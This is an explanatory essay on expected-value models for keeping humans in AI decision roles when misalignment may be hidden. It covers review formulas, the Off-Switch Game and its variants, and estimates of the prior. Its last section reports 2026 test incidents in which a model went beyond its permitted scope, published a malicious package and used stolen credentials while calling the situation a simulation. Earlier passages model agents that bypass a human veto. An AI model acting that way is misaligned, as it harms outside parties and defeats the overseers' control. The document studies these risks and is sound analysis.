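# Expected-value models of keeping humans in decision roles when AI may be misaligned

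## The terms of the calculation and how they combine

An expected-value model of human oversight compares the cost of keeping a person involved in the decisions of an artificial intelligence (AI) system with the harm that person prevents on average. The person might approve each decision, watch the system at work, hold a veto or make the final choice. The model covers only the harm an AI might do by pursuing aims its developers never intended, without anyone knowing. The harm prevented can be worth many times the cost of the role if such aims are likely enough and the person can do something about them, but it is close to zero if the aims are very unlikely or the person would never notice them.

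### What a human decision role is

A human decision role is a position in which a person approves, vetoes, monitors or takes decisions that an AI could take alone. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) reproduces a scale of automation levels that dates from 1979. At the lowest level, a person does everything unaided. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests options and the person decides; the computer picks an option and carries it out only if the person approves; the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead; and the computer acts and informs the person afterwards. At the highest level, the computer acts and ignores people altogether. Handoff refers to the levels near the top, where AI systems take important decisions without waiting for human checks.

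If an approver fails to respond, the action does not happen, whereas it goes ahead if a veto holder fails to respond. A monitor often steps in later still, when the action is under way or over, and can only limit the damage.

Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 accidents in aviation, shipping, chemical plants and elsewhere, and concluded that no single level guarantees safety, because failures had occurred at several levels. The value of a role therefore depends less on its title than on what the person can see and do. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening in it to reduce risk. They add that a person must be able to recognise when to intervene and have enough control to do it. They warn that a badly designed role can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, creating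 only an illusion of control.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The expected-value calculation uses only that measure, so it leaves out other reasons for keeping a human in the role, such as dignity or accountability. Many people hold for those reasons that a human should decide on a prison sentence even if a machine would decide equally well, and they may be right. In the calculation, however, a role that prevents no harm has a value of zero minus its cost.

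### Hidden misalignment and ordinary error

An AI's principals are the people or organisations on whose behalf it acts. An AI has hidden misalignment if it pursues aims that its principals would reject and tests before deployment have not detected this. The misalignment counts as hidden whether the AI concealed its aims or the testers never created a situation in which those aims would show.

Tests can predict ordinary errors more reliably than deliberate misbehaviour. If an AI misreads three invoices in a test set of 10,000, and the test invoices resemble the real ones, the company can expect about three misreadings per 10,000 in service and decide whether that is tolerable. The test result carries over because a smudged decimal point is equally likely to be misread in a test and in service. An AI that pursues its own aims and can recognise a test might divert no money in 10,000 trials and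 then divert a great deal in service. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work), makes a similar distinction. It argues that mistakes involve no adversary, so standard safety engineering such as testing can cut the risk drastically. The plan therefore puts its main effort into misalignment and deliberate misuse.

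This division is reasonable for planning, but in practice one reviewer handles both kinds of problem. The person who looks for diverted payments will also catch some misread invoices, and a company might well keep the role for that reason alone. The formula below omits that benefit and counts only the harm from misalignment.

### The terms, with an example

The expected value of a gamble is its average result over very many repetitions. It is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 2% chance of losing $50 million has an expected value of minus $1 million, although anyone who takes the gamble once will lose either $50 million or nothing.

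Suppose, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, that a company lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) handle its payments. An employee reviews every payment and can freeze the account. There is a 2% chance that the agent has hidden misalignment that will lead it, once during the year, to make a series of transfers to accounts from which the company can never recover the money. If nobody intervenes, the transfers will total $50 million. They look like ordinary supplier payments, so the employee has only a 20% chance of noticing them, and by then half the money, on average, is gone. The review costs the company $60,000 a year in the employee's time, late payments and legitimate payments frozen by mistake.

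| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | p | The probability, before the role does its work, that the deployed AI has hidden misalignment that will cause the harm in question | 0.02 |
| Detection probability | d | The chance that the human notices a misaligned act, given that it occurs and that the human reviews it | 0.2 |
| Power to act | a | The expected share of the harm that people can still prevent once they have noticed | 0.5 |
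| Loss at stake | L | The harm a misaligned act causes if nobody stops it | $50 million |
| Friction cost | C | Everything the human role costs: labour, delay, false alarms and the mistakes people introduce | $60,000 |
| False alarm | – | A human block or reversal of an AI decision that was sound | part of C |
| Review share | r | The fraction of the AI's decisions that a person examines | 1 |
| Value of the role | V | Expected harm prevented minus friction cost | $40,000 |
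| Break-even probability | – | The prior probability at which the role just pays for itself | 1.2% |

The formula for V comes from comparing the company with and without the employee. Without the employee, the expected loss is p × L, which is $1 million. With the employee, a misaligned act can go two ways. With probability 1 − d nobody notices, and the company loses the whole of L. With probability d the employee notices and saves the share a, and the company loses only (1 − a) × L. The expected loss with the employee is therefore

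p × [(1 − d) × L + d × (1 − a) × L] = p × L × (1 − d × a),

which is $900,000. The difference between the two expected losses is p × d × a × L, or $100,000. That is the expected harm prevented. Subtracting the friction cost gives

V = p × d × a × L − C,

and in the example V = $100,000 − $60,000 = $40,000.

No actual year looks like this average. In 49 years out of 50, the agent does nothing ruinous and the company is $60,000 poorer. The employee catches a misaligned act in one year out of 250, and then saves $25 million on average. If the numbers held steady for a decade, there would be about a 96% chance that the employee caught nothing in that time. A manager who judged the role by its record would very probably abolish it, and on these numbers would be wrong. Even so, the role removes only a tenth of the expected loss, and the other $900,000 remains.

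It helps to keep d and a separate, even though the formula uses only their product, because people fail at the two tasks for different reasons. In 1976, Curry and Gai split the response to a system failure into detection, identification and corrective action, with errors possible at each, according to a review of failure-detection research by MITRE, a US research organisation. In the payments example, identification is part of both terms. The employee must see that a transfer is wrong, which belongs to d, and must then work out which other transfers belong to the same scheme before freezing the right ones, which belongs to a. Better training in what fraud looks like would raise d, while a button that freezes every account at once would raise a.

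### The break-even probability

Of the five inputs, p is the one a company can least easily look up. One way round this is to ask how large p would have to be. Setting V to zero and solving for p gives

break-even probability = C / (d × a × L).

In the example, this is $60,000 / (0.2 × 0.5 × $50 million), or 1.2%. The company then only has to decide whether p is above 1.2%, and people who disagree about whether p is 2% or 3% may still agree on that.

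The threshold is only as good as the numbers inside it. Suppose the employee's chance of noticing is 5%, not 20%. The expected harm prevented falls to $25,000, V becomes −$35,000 and the break-even probability rises to 4.8%. The agent is no safer than before and the stakes haven't changed, yet the role has gone from a sound purchase to a waste of money because the employee is worse at spotting bad transfers. (The sensible response might be to improve the role before scrapping it. The formula can price that choice too, if someone can estimate what the improvement would cost and how much it would raise d.)

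Simpler rules of this kind are easy to misapply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing one action of an AI agent with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. When errors don't spread from one action to the next, its rule is to review every action if the expected harm exceeds the review cost, and otherwise none. This is the break-even test above with a perfect reviewer, where d and a both equal 1. Applying it to the payments company overstates the case for the employee, because it compares $1 million of expected harm with $60,000 of cost, a ratio of nearly 17 to 1. With the employee's actual values of d and a, the ratio is 1.7 to 1.

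Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a rule for deciding which machine-read documents a person should check, allowing for reviewers' mistakes. Review is worthwhile only if the machine's chance of being correct is below 1 − (the error rate left after review) − (review cost / loss from an error). If reviewers leave 1% of items wrong, and a check costs $2 against a loss of $100, a person should check any item on which the machine's chance of being correct is under 97%. Lonkar offers the rule as a design specification and has not tested it on real reviewers. A bank can compare the machine's confidence with the right answers on thousands of labelled documents, but nobody has a labelled collection of AI systems with known hidden aims to estimate p in the misalignment calculation.

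### Why the benefit is a product

The harm prevented is a product because each step depends on the one before it. The AI must act in a misaligned way, someone must notice, and some of the harm must still be preventable, so the benefit is zero if any factor is zero.

A factor close to zero is nearly as bad as one at zero. Suppose the employee's chance of noticing, d, is one in a thousand. Even if the agent is certain to be misaligned and the employee, once alerted, can recover every cent, the expected harm prevented is 1 × 0.001 × 1 × $50 million, or $50,000, which is less than the $60,000 cost. Three of the four factors are probabilities or shares and can't exceed 1, which limits how far they can make up for a bad one. The loss at stake, L, has no such limit, so a large enough L will push V above zero for any d that isn't exactly zero. Anyone who argues for keeping a reviewer who notices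 almost nothing because the stakes are enormous is relying on this. The arithmetic is valid, but the conclusion depends entirely on d being one in a thousand rather than zero, and no ordinary test of reviewers could tell the two apart.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, arrive at a similar product for system failures in general. Their expected loss is the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. People affect the middle factor, which corresponds to 1 − d × a in the derivation above. Srivastava and Sah show that, under their assumptions, this factor equals the probability that the faulty output is executed, which a company can influence through how fast it detects failures and how easily it can override them. To give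 a system a single automation score, they take the worst of its scores on decision authority, ease of override and speed of detection, because one gap is enough to let a failure through. A system whose failures people never detect therefore counts as fully automated, even if they can override it at will.

Their illustration is Knight Capital, a US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, the firm deployed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Staff eventually noticed the problem and stopped it. Srivastava and Sah put the firm's maximum exposure at about $500 million, so on that estimate the staff saved roughly an eighth of what was at stake, which puts their power to act at about 0.12. The paper also estimates that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. That figure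 deserves little weight because it depends on an assumed 15% chance of failure turning into harm and on a 98% chance of the initial failure, which the paper obtains by treating one realised disaster as an average.

Knight's case also shows a limit of expected value. The loss nearly exhausted the firm's capital, and another company later acquired the firm. An expected-value calculation treats a one-in-fifty chance of losing $50 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss has good reason to pay more for a human role than V alone would justify.

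### Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion

Engineers have long asked which tasks to give to people and which to machines, a problem they call function allocation. The best-known early answer is a list Paul Fitts published in 1951, which credited humans with judgment and improvisation and machines with speed and repetition. Lists like this gave no systematic way to divide the work in a complex system. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that many of the methods published since 1983 were still qualitative and descriptive.

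Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, took a quantitative route. Their problem was whether a human or an automatic device should have the job of detecting failures in some system. They borrowed from signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick out a signal from noise, in which an observer can go wrong by missing a real signal (a miss) or by reporting one that isn't there (a false alarm). Their criterion requires the probabilities of both errors for the human and for the automation, together with the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions and the prior probability of failure. Reconstructed from those inputs, the rule is to prefer the human when

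p × (automation's miss rate − human's miss rate) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × (human's false-alarm rate − automation's false-alarm rate) × cost of a false alarm.

p is the prior probability of failure, and each cost is how much worse it is to get that case wrong than right. The left side is the gain from the human missing fewer failures, and the right side is the loss from the human raising more false alarms. False alarms can happen only when nothing has failed, so the right side includes the factor 1 − p.

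In a made-up example, the human misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound cases, while the automation misses 40% and raises a false alarm on 1%. A miss costs $100,000 and a false alarm $1,000. If one case in 100 is a failure, the human's lower miss rate saves an average of $200 per case and the extra false alarms cost about $40, so the human should have the job. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, the saving drops to $20 while the extra false alarms still cost about $40, so the automation should have it. With the same error rates and costs, the better choice switches at a prior probability of failure of about 0.2%.

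The formula for V is a special case of this criterion, in which the automation is replaced with no detector at all, so every failure is missed and there are no false alarms. The human's miss rate is 1 − d and catching a failure saves a × L, so the left side becomes p × d × a × L. The right side becomes the expected cost of the human's false alarms, which is one part of the friction cost C. Adding wages, delay and the rest of C to the right side makes the criterion equivalent to V > 0.

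Working through the older criterion also shows that d and C are linked, which is not apparent from the short formula. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a checker who sees a noisy signal, higher on average when an error is present, and objects whenever the signal passes a threshold. Suppose an error raises the signal by one standard deviation. A checker who sets the threshold so as to object to 5% of sound items will catch 26% of the errors. If the same checker lowers the threshold so as to object to 20% of sound items, the figure rises to 56%. The paper fixes the false-alarm rate because, without some limit or penalty on false alarms, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. In the payments company, for example, an employee who froze every transfer would have a d of 1, but the company could not operate. Anyone who quotes a detection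 probability should therefore also give the corresponding false-alarm rate.

### When the possible failure is the AI's own aims

In Sheridan and Parasuraman's problem, either a human or an automated system monitors something else, such as an engine, that fails at the same rate whoever is watching. With hidden misalignment, the automation itself may be what fails, and most of the inputs to the calculation become harder to obtain.

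The prior can't be estimated the way an engine's failure rate can, because nothing comparable to maintenance records exists for the aims of a new AI model. Miss rates are also harder to measure. An airline can simulate a hundred engine failures, count how many the crew catches and expect a similar rate in the air. But a misaligned agent may be able to choose when it acts, or choose a kind of act that the reviewer is bad at recognising, so the relevant d can be far below the rate at which the same reviewer catches honest mistakes. The automation's own miss rate is affected too, because an agent that is diverting money is very unlikely to report it.

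*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies this point to a real safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The case concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned aims. It relied on the assumption that AI systems working inside the company would face oversight at least as strong and effective as that of human employees. The reviewers objected that the company had asserted this without demonstrating it, and listed ways in which an AI differs from an employee. It acts faster, which lowers a. It can produce more than people can realistically review, and may have narrow superhuman skills that they can't follow, both of which make a bad act more likely to go unnoticed. Many instances also run on the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine a model's behaviour), so they can share a flaw that could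 make them all fail in the same way. This is called common-cause misalignment. A company with a hundred human clerks doesn't expect them all to embezzle for the same reason, but it has to consider that possibility with a hundred copies of one agent.

The reviewers' most awkward point is that when AI systems help write the code, monitors and logs that people later use to oversee AI, they also help determine d and a.

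There is also an effect in the other direction. Srivastava and Sah assume that the probability of failure doesn't depend on the level of automation, but note that this assumption can break down, for instance if companies test highly automated systems more carefully. It can also break down if the AI is misaligned, since the AI may behave well because a person is watching. The person's role would then prevent harm even if they detected nothing, and a V that counts only detected acts would be too low. No one knows how often this happens, and if the AI just waits to act until the person looks away, the harm is only delayed.

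### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula covers a single period. If the company catches a misaligned act this year and withdraws the agent, it also prevents harm in later years, which V doesn't count. But an employee who has seen only sound payments for three years may check less carefully than in the first month.

The calculation also covers only one kind of misalignment. The payments agent might instead skim small sums for months, with a higher prior, a better chance of detection and far less at stake. Suppose p is 0.05 for skimming, d is 0.4, a is 0.9 and L is $1 million. The same employee then prevents a further $18,000 of expected harm at no extra cost, and V rises to $58,000. A full calculation would sum p × d × a × L over every kind of misalignment that the role guards against and subtract C once.

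The calculation also treats the terms as independent. Multiplying them is valid if each number is conditional on the ones before it, so that d is the chance of noticing this particular sort of act by this particular sort of AI. In practice, people estimate d from tests on ordinary errors, a from emergency drills and L from the accounts, even though an AI that can cause a larger loss is probably also harder to catch. The example also assumes that nothing else would have stopped the transfers without the employee, and that the agent faces one dangerous decision a year, when a real agent might face thousands.

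## How the value depends on what would happen without the human

The payments calculation assumed that the company would run the agent with or without the employee. Suppose instead that the managers would refuse to run it unsupervised. Removing the employee would then not expose anyone to a $50 million theft, because the agent would not be running. The company would lose only what the agent had been saving it. The employee, the agent and the risk are the same in both cases, but the value of the role differs because it depends on whether the company would run the agent without the employee.

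### A veto as information

A person with a veto helps by telling good acts from bad ones. Let U be the value of a proposed act to the people it affects, with doing nothing counted as zero. Without the person, the choice has to rest on the average of U, written E[U]. The best available result is E[U] if that is positive and zero if it isn't, or max(E[U], 0) for short. A person who knows U and can block the act will let it through when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, which gives E[max(U, 0)] on average. The veto is therefore worth

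E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative as long as the veto is free and the person makes no mistakes.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Her utility from the booking could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking gives 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with 60% probability, and her average utility is then 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets zero. Asking therefore gives 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Alice's veto is worth 18 − 10 = 8.

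If the range instead runs from −60 to 40, Rob wouldn't book on its own, because the average is −10. If it asks, there is a 40% chance of a booking worth 20 on average, so the veto is again worth 8. This time the 8 comes from good bookings that Rob would have missed, whereas in Russell's version it comes from bad bookings that Alice stops. With a range from −50 to 50, the average is 0, so Rob has no reason to prefer booking or not booking, and the veto is worth 12.5. Neth also tries −10 to 90, where Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking outright gives 40 and asking gives 40.5, so the veto is worth only 0.5.

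### An AI that is either safe or ruinous

The same reasoning applies to a decision about a whole AI system. Suppose that the system yields a benefit B if it is aligned and a loss L if it is not, and that the probability of misalignment is p. A perfect, free veto keeps the benefit and removes the loss, so the average result with it is (1 − p) × B. Without it, deploying the system gives (1 − p) × B − p × L, and shelving it gives zero. If deployment is the better of those two options, the veto adds p × L. If shelving is better, the veto adds (1 − p) × B. Whichever option is better, the addition is the smaller of the two amounts:

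value of a perfect veto = min(p × L, (1 − p) × B).

The two are equal when p = B / (B + L). At that value of p, deploying without a human has the same expected value as not deploying, and the veto is worth most.

In this example, the payments agent saves the company $2 million a year if it is aligned, and the same $50 million is at stake if it is misaligned.

| p | p × L | (1 − p) × B | Best choice without a veto | Value of a perfect veto |
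|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.05 million | $2.00 million | Deploy | $0.05 million |
| 1% | $0.50 million | $1.98 million | Deploy | $0.50 million |
| 2% | $1.00 million | $1.96 million | Deploy | $1.00 million |
| 3.8% | $1.92 million | $1.92 million | Either | $1.92 million |
| 10% | $5.00 million | $1.80 million | Shelve | $1.80 million |
| 50% | $25.00 million | $1.00 million | Shelve | $1.00 million |

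The veto's value rises with p only until p reaches about 3.8%. Above that, the company wouldn't run the agent without the veto, so the veto is worth at most the benefit of running the agent. Multiplying p by L when p is 50% would credit the veto with preventing $25 million of expected harm, but the company would have avoided that harm anyway by not running the agent.

The employee in the payments example, a more realistic reviewer than a perfect veto, prevents only a tenth of the expected loss and costs $60,000. At p = 3.8%, the employee is still worth about $132,000 a year. That value falls to zero by the time p reaches about 4.1%, because above that the agent loses money on average even with the employee in place. A perfect veto could make a dangerous agent worth running at almost any p, but this employee can do so only between 3.8% and 4.1%.

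The basic formula from the previous section can give an employee a positive value even when adding the employee leaves the company worse off on average. At p = 10%, that value is $440,000. But if the company would have shelved the agent without a human in the loop, adding the employee changes the average result from zero to a loss of $2.76 million, because the company now runs the agent and the employee catches only some of the thefts.

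The $440,000 is the right figure if the company would have run the agent anyway, perhaps because its rivals were running theirs. Using the term max(E[U], 0) means assuming that whoever decides without the human decides well, which companies don't always do. Estimating the value of a human role therefore requires a forecast of what the organisation would actually do without it.

A veto is also worth nothing if its holder can't tell which actions to block. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab is worth +430 on average if the rack is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing, so blocking it is better only if the chance of a failing bracket is above 430 / 1,270, or about 0.34. The operator puts that chance at 0.30. A perfect veto would be worth 0.30 × 840 =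 252, but the operator can't see the bracket. Since the grab is still worth +49 on average, she would let the robot go ahead every time.

The robot's sensors have detected the damage. If everyone understands that the robot asks for approval only when it has found a hazard, the request itself is a warning, and the operator can stop the grab. Tong subtracts 100 for each request and assumes only a 50% chance that the operator is someone who would object to the hazard. Asking still gains 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average over never asking, but only if the robot would choose to give the warning.

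### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when an AI would choose to leave a human able to stop it. In a game with one human and one robot, the robot moves first and has three options: act at once, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling the off switch); propose the act and wait; or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the act or switches the robot off. The act is worth U whether the robot acts at once or the human allows it, and switching off is worth zero.

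The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot. The robot tries to maximize U for the human, though it has only a range of beliefs about what U is.

The human moves last and, if rational, allows the act when U is zero or more and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot. The best it can do without waiting is max(E[U], 0). The difference is the value of the veto derived above, calculated with the robot's own beliefs. It can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks good and bad outcomes are both possible. Such a robot has a reason to keep its off switch working even if it is fairly confident in its plan. If it is certain about U, it gains nothing by waiting and loses if there is any chance the human will choose wrongly.

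Humans sometimes choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. They model error by having the human allow an act of value U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means a more error-prone human. Mistakes are therefore rarer when more is at stake. With β = 10, the human allows an act worth 10 about 73% of the time and an act worth −10 about 27% of the time.

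They then suppose that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot's incentive to wait comes to

σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first part is the gain from a human who reacts to real differences in value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) reduces this to a test in which the robot waits if its estimate μ satisfies |μ| ≤ σ² / (2β). With β = 10 and σ = 20, it waits whenever its estimate lies between −20 and 20. Halving its uncertainty σ to 10 shrinks the range to between −5 and 5.

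In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. A designer might make the robot as uncertain as possible so that it always asks, but in the simulations extra uncertainty made it less useful as well as more likely to wait. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When deferring stops paying

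*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) objects that the original analysis isn't fully game-theoretic, because the erring human follows a fixed rule and game theory requires rational players. It replaces that human with a rational player who, with some probability, wants what is good for the human and otherwise wants the opposite. This covers any pattern of mistakes in a choice between two options and removes the need for bell curves. Five numbers then determine what the robot should do: the chance that the act is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case.

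Their result carries over directly to the company's problem. Keep d as before, let f be the chance that the person blocks a sound system, and suppose that noticing a misaligned act is always enough to prevent all of the harm (a = 1). Deploying with the person in place is then worth

(1 − p) × (1 − f) × B − p × (1 − d) × L.

(The printed theorem uses the human's chance of being right in its last term, but the proof correctly uses the chance of being wrong.) Compared with unsupervised deployment, the person adds p × d × L and loses (1 − p) × f × B in blocked benefits. Compared with shelving, the person adds the full expression above, which can easily be negative.

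A human veto remains worthwhile at higher error rates when the decision is close. In Russell's version of the hotel example, Alice could give the wrong answer up to about 31% of the time before Rob did better by booking without asking. In the version where Rob is 90% confident, Neth puts the limit at around 1.2%. Alice might mishear the question, or say yes to be polite. Neth argues that a capable AI will assign some probability to such errors, since otherwise it would have a poor model of people. For any error rate above zero, the AI will stop asking if it is confident enough.

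Neth also points out that listening to someone differs from deferring to them. At an error rate of 2%, deferring to Alice gives slightly less than the 40 that Rob gets by booking outright. Rob could still hear her answer without losing any value, but it would book whatever she said. Whether that is sensible depends on Rob's prior beliefs about what Alice wants. The Off-Switch Game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly in advance, but Neth objects that specifying a correct prior over those preferences is probably just as hard.

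Neth's other reason is that an AI might not value information. A theorem published by I. J. Good in 1967 shows that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off, but the proof assumes a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. An AI built to give extra weight to worst cases can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it. So can an AI that allows for mistakes in its own updating, and a sophisticated AI would have reason to allow for them because exact updating is computationally intractable in general. The misleading-signals objection seems the more pressing of the two, since it requires only a person who sometimes gives the wrong answer. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) recounts earlier work showing that the guarantee fails if errors in the AI's model of the world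 lead it to compute the wrong probabilities.

Asking the human every time can be a mistake, even if the human is perfectly rational, when the AI knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that writes code to delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0.

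An assistant that couldn't ask the user would average 0.5 by running the legacy code. If it always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. The user's veto therefore adds 0.5 when it covers all code and 1.25 when it covers only modern code, where a mistake does more damage. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information doesn't always make the assistant ask more often. In a variant with three versions, letting the user see the full version number raises the average result from 1 to 4/3, but under the best policy the assistant then asks less often.

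Agrawal and colleagues extended the game to several AIs and found that agents that would each defer when alone may stop deferring when they act together. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can veto either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, and if both campaigns run, they share one budget. When the other agent is switched off, each slightly prefers asking the manager (worth 0.49) to launching without asking (0.48). When both are active, an agent that waits gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do badly. The only stable outcome (in which neither agent gains by changing course alone) is for both to launch without asking, although each expects a better result if both wait. Agrawal and colleagues proved that deference carries over from one agent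 to a group when the values of the separate acts simply add up, but even a small departure from this condition can be enough to stop the agents deferring.

### Why the perfect veto is a ceiling

All these robots and assistants have the same goals as the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume no inherent misalignment between the two players, and problems arise in their game only because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation in advance. An AI with hidden misalignment, however, may be quite sure of its own aims. If its goal is to divert money, it gains nothing by asking the employee for permission and may be refused.

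If an aligned agent always waits for approval and a misaligned one always bypasses the human, the average result is (1 − p) × B − p × L, the same as with no human at all. This is true even if the person never makes a mistake when asked, because only the aligned agent's acts come up for approval, and those didn't need to be stopped. If the misaligned agent bypasses the human 80% of the time, a person who stops every one of its acts that does come up for approval prevents only a fifth of the expected loss, p × L.

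Developers can try to train deference into a system directly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the Off-Switch Game to many steps and gives the AI an incentive to permit oversight through its learned rewards, even if it isn't uncertain about what the human wants. This might work well, but it relies on training having produced the intended behaviour, which it hasn't done if the AI has hidden misalignment.

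The smaller of p × L and (1 − p) × B is therefore the most that a human veto can be worth in a single period, provided the organisation would otherwise choose sensibly between deploying and shelving. If it would deploy regardless, the limit is p × L. An agent that behaves only because someone is watching doesn't raise these limits, since p × L already counts all the harm there is to prevent. (A person who could substitute a better decision, and not just block a bad one, might add more.)

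The ceiling is useful because it can be calculated without estimating how good the reviewer is. If p is 0.1%, a perfect veto over the payments agent is worth $50,000 a year. The employee costs $60,000, so even a perfect reviewer would not prevent enough loss from misaligned acts to cover that cost.

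## How likely it is that an AI is misaligned without anyone knowing

Keeping the payments employee is a waste of money if p is 0.1% but worthwhile if p is 2%. There is no established value for p, and much of the evidence people cite for it measures something else.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Suppose the company asks three people how likely its payments agent is to be misaligned. They could give different answers and all be right. A researcher says there is a 10% chance that the model has hidden misalignment. An auditor reports that the agent misbehaves in 3% of its tasks, mostly by claiming to have made checks it skipped. A security specialist thinks that if the agent has hidden misalignment, there is a 20% chance that this will lead it to steal the $50 million this year.

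In the formula, p is the researcher's figure multiplied by the specialist's, which gives 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, the value used in the payments example. The auditor's 3% isn't part of the calculation, and it can overstate or understate the danger. An agent that skips a check on 3% of 100,000 payments a year commits 3,000 misaligned acts but may never steal anything. Another agent might make one ruinous transfer in 100,000 payments, a misbehaviour rate of 0.001%, which most auditors would round to zero.

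Real figures can differ even more. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs, so acts this serious turned up in roughly one transcript in 69 million. Anthropic then simulated the situation with a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

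Nearly all of the 481 million transcripts came from situations with no such opening, so the overall rate is very weak evidence of what the model does when it gets one. The 82% is probably inflated, because the automated auditor that ran the simulation was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. To estimate p from the 82%, a company would also need the probability that its own agent meets such conditions during the year.

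### What the 2026 incidents say about p

Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service. It used an address from the service to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

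The model repeatedly described all this as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic tested whether that explained its behavior by editing the evidence it saw and re-running it from points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that they reflected two forms of misalignment: reasoning biased towards whatever justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It also admitted that its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. It had never run a test using a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no permitted solution.

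These were therefore cases of hidden misalignment, although Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. The incidents are good evidence that pre-release tests can miss serious misalignment. They should raise p most for harms that come from pushing a task too far, such as a payments agent bypassing a security control to pay a supplier on time. They are much weaker evidence that an agent would plan a theft for its own ends. The models were also running without the public versions' safeguards, in exercises that told them to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

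### Developers' risk ratings

Anthropic also publishes overall judgements of risk. In a February 2026 report, it rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6's own actions would contribute significantly to a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". In April, its rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The June system card for Mythos 5 (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) again rated alignment risk as "very low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had said "low". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report because of the cybersecurity incidents. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 repeats the "low" rating, which Anthropic attributes to increased uncertainty after those incidents.

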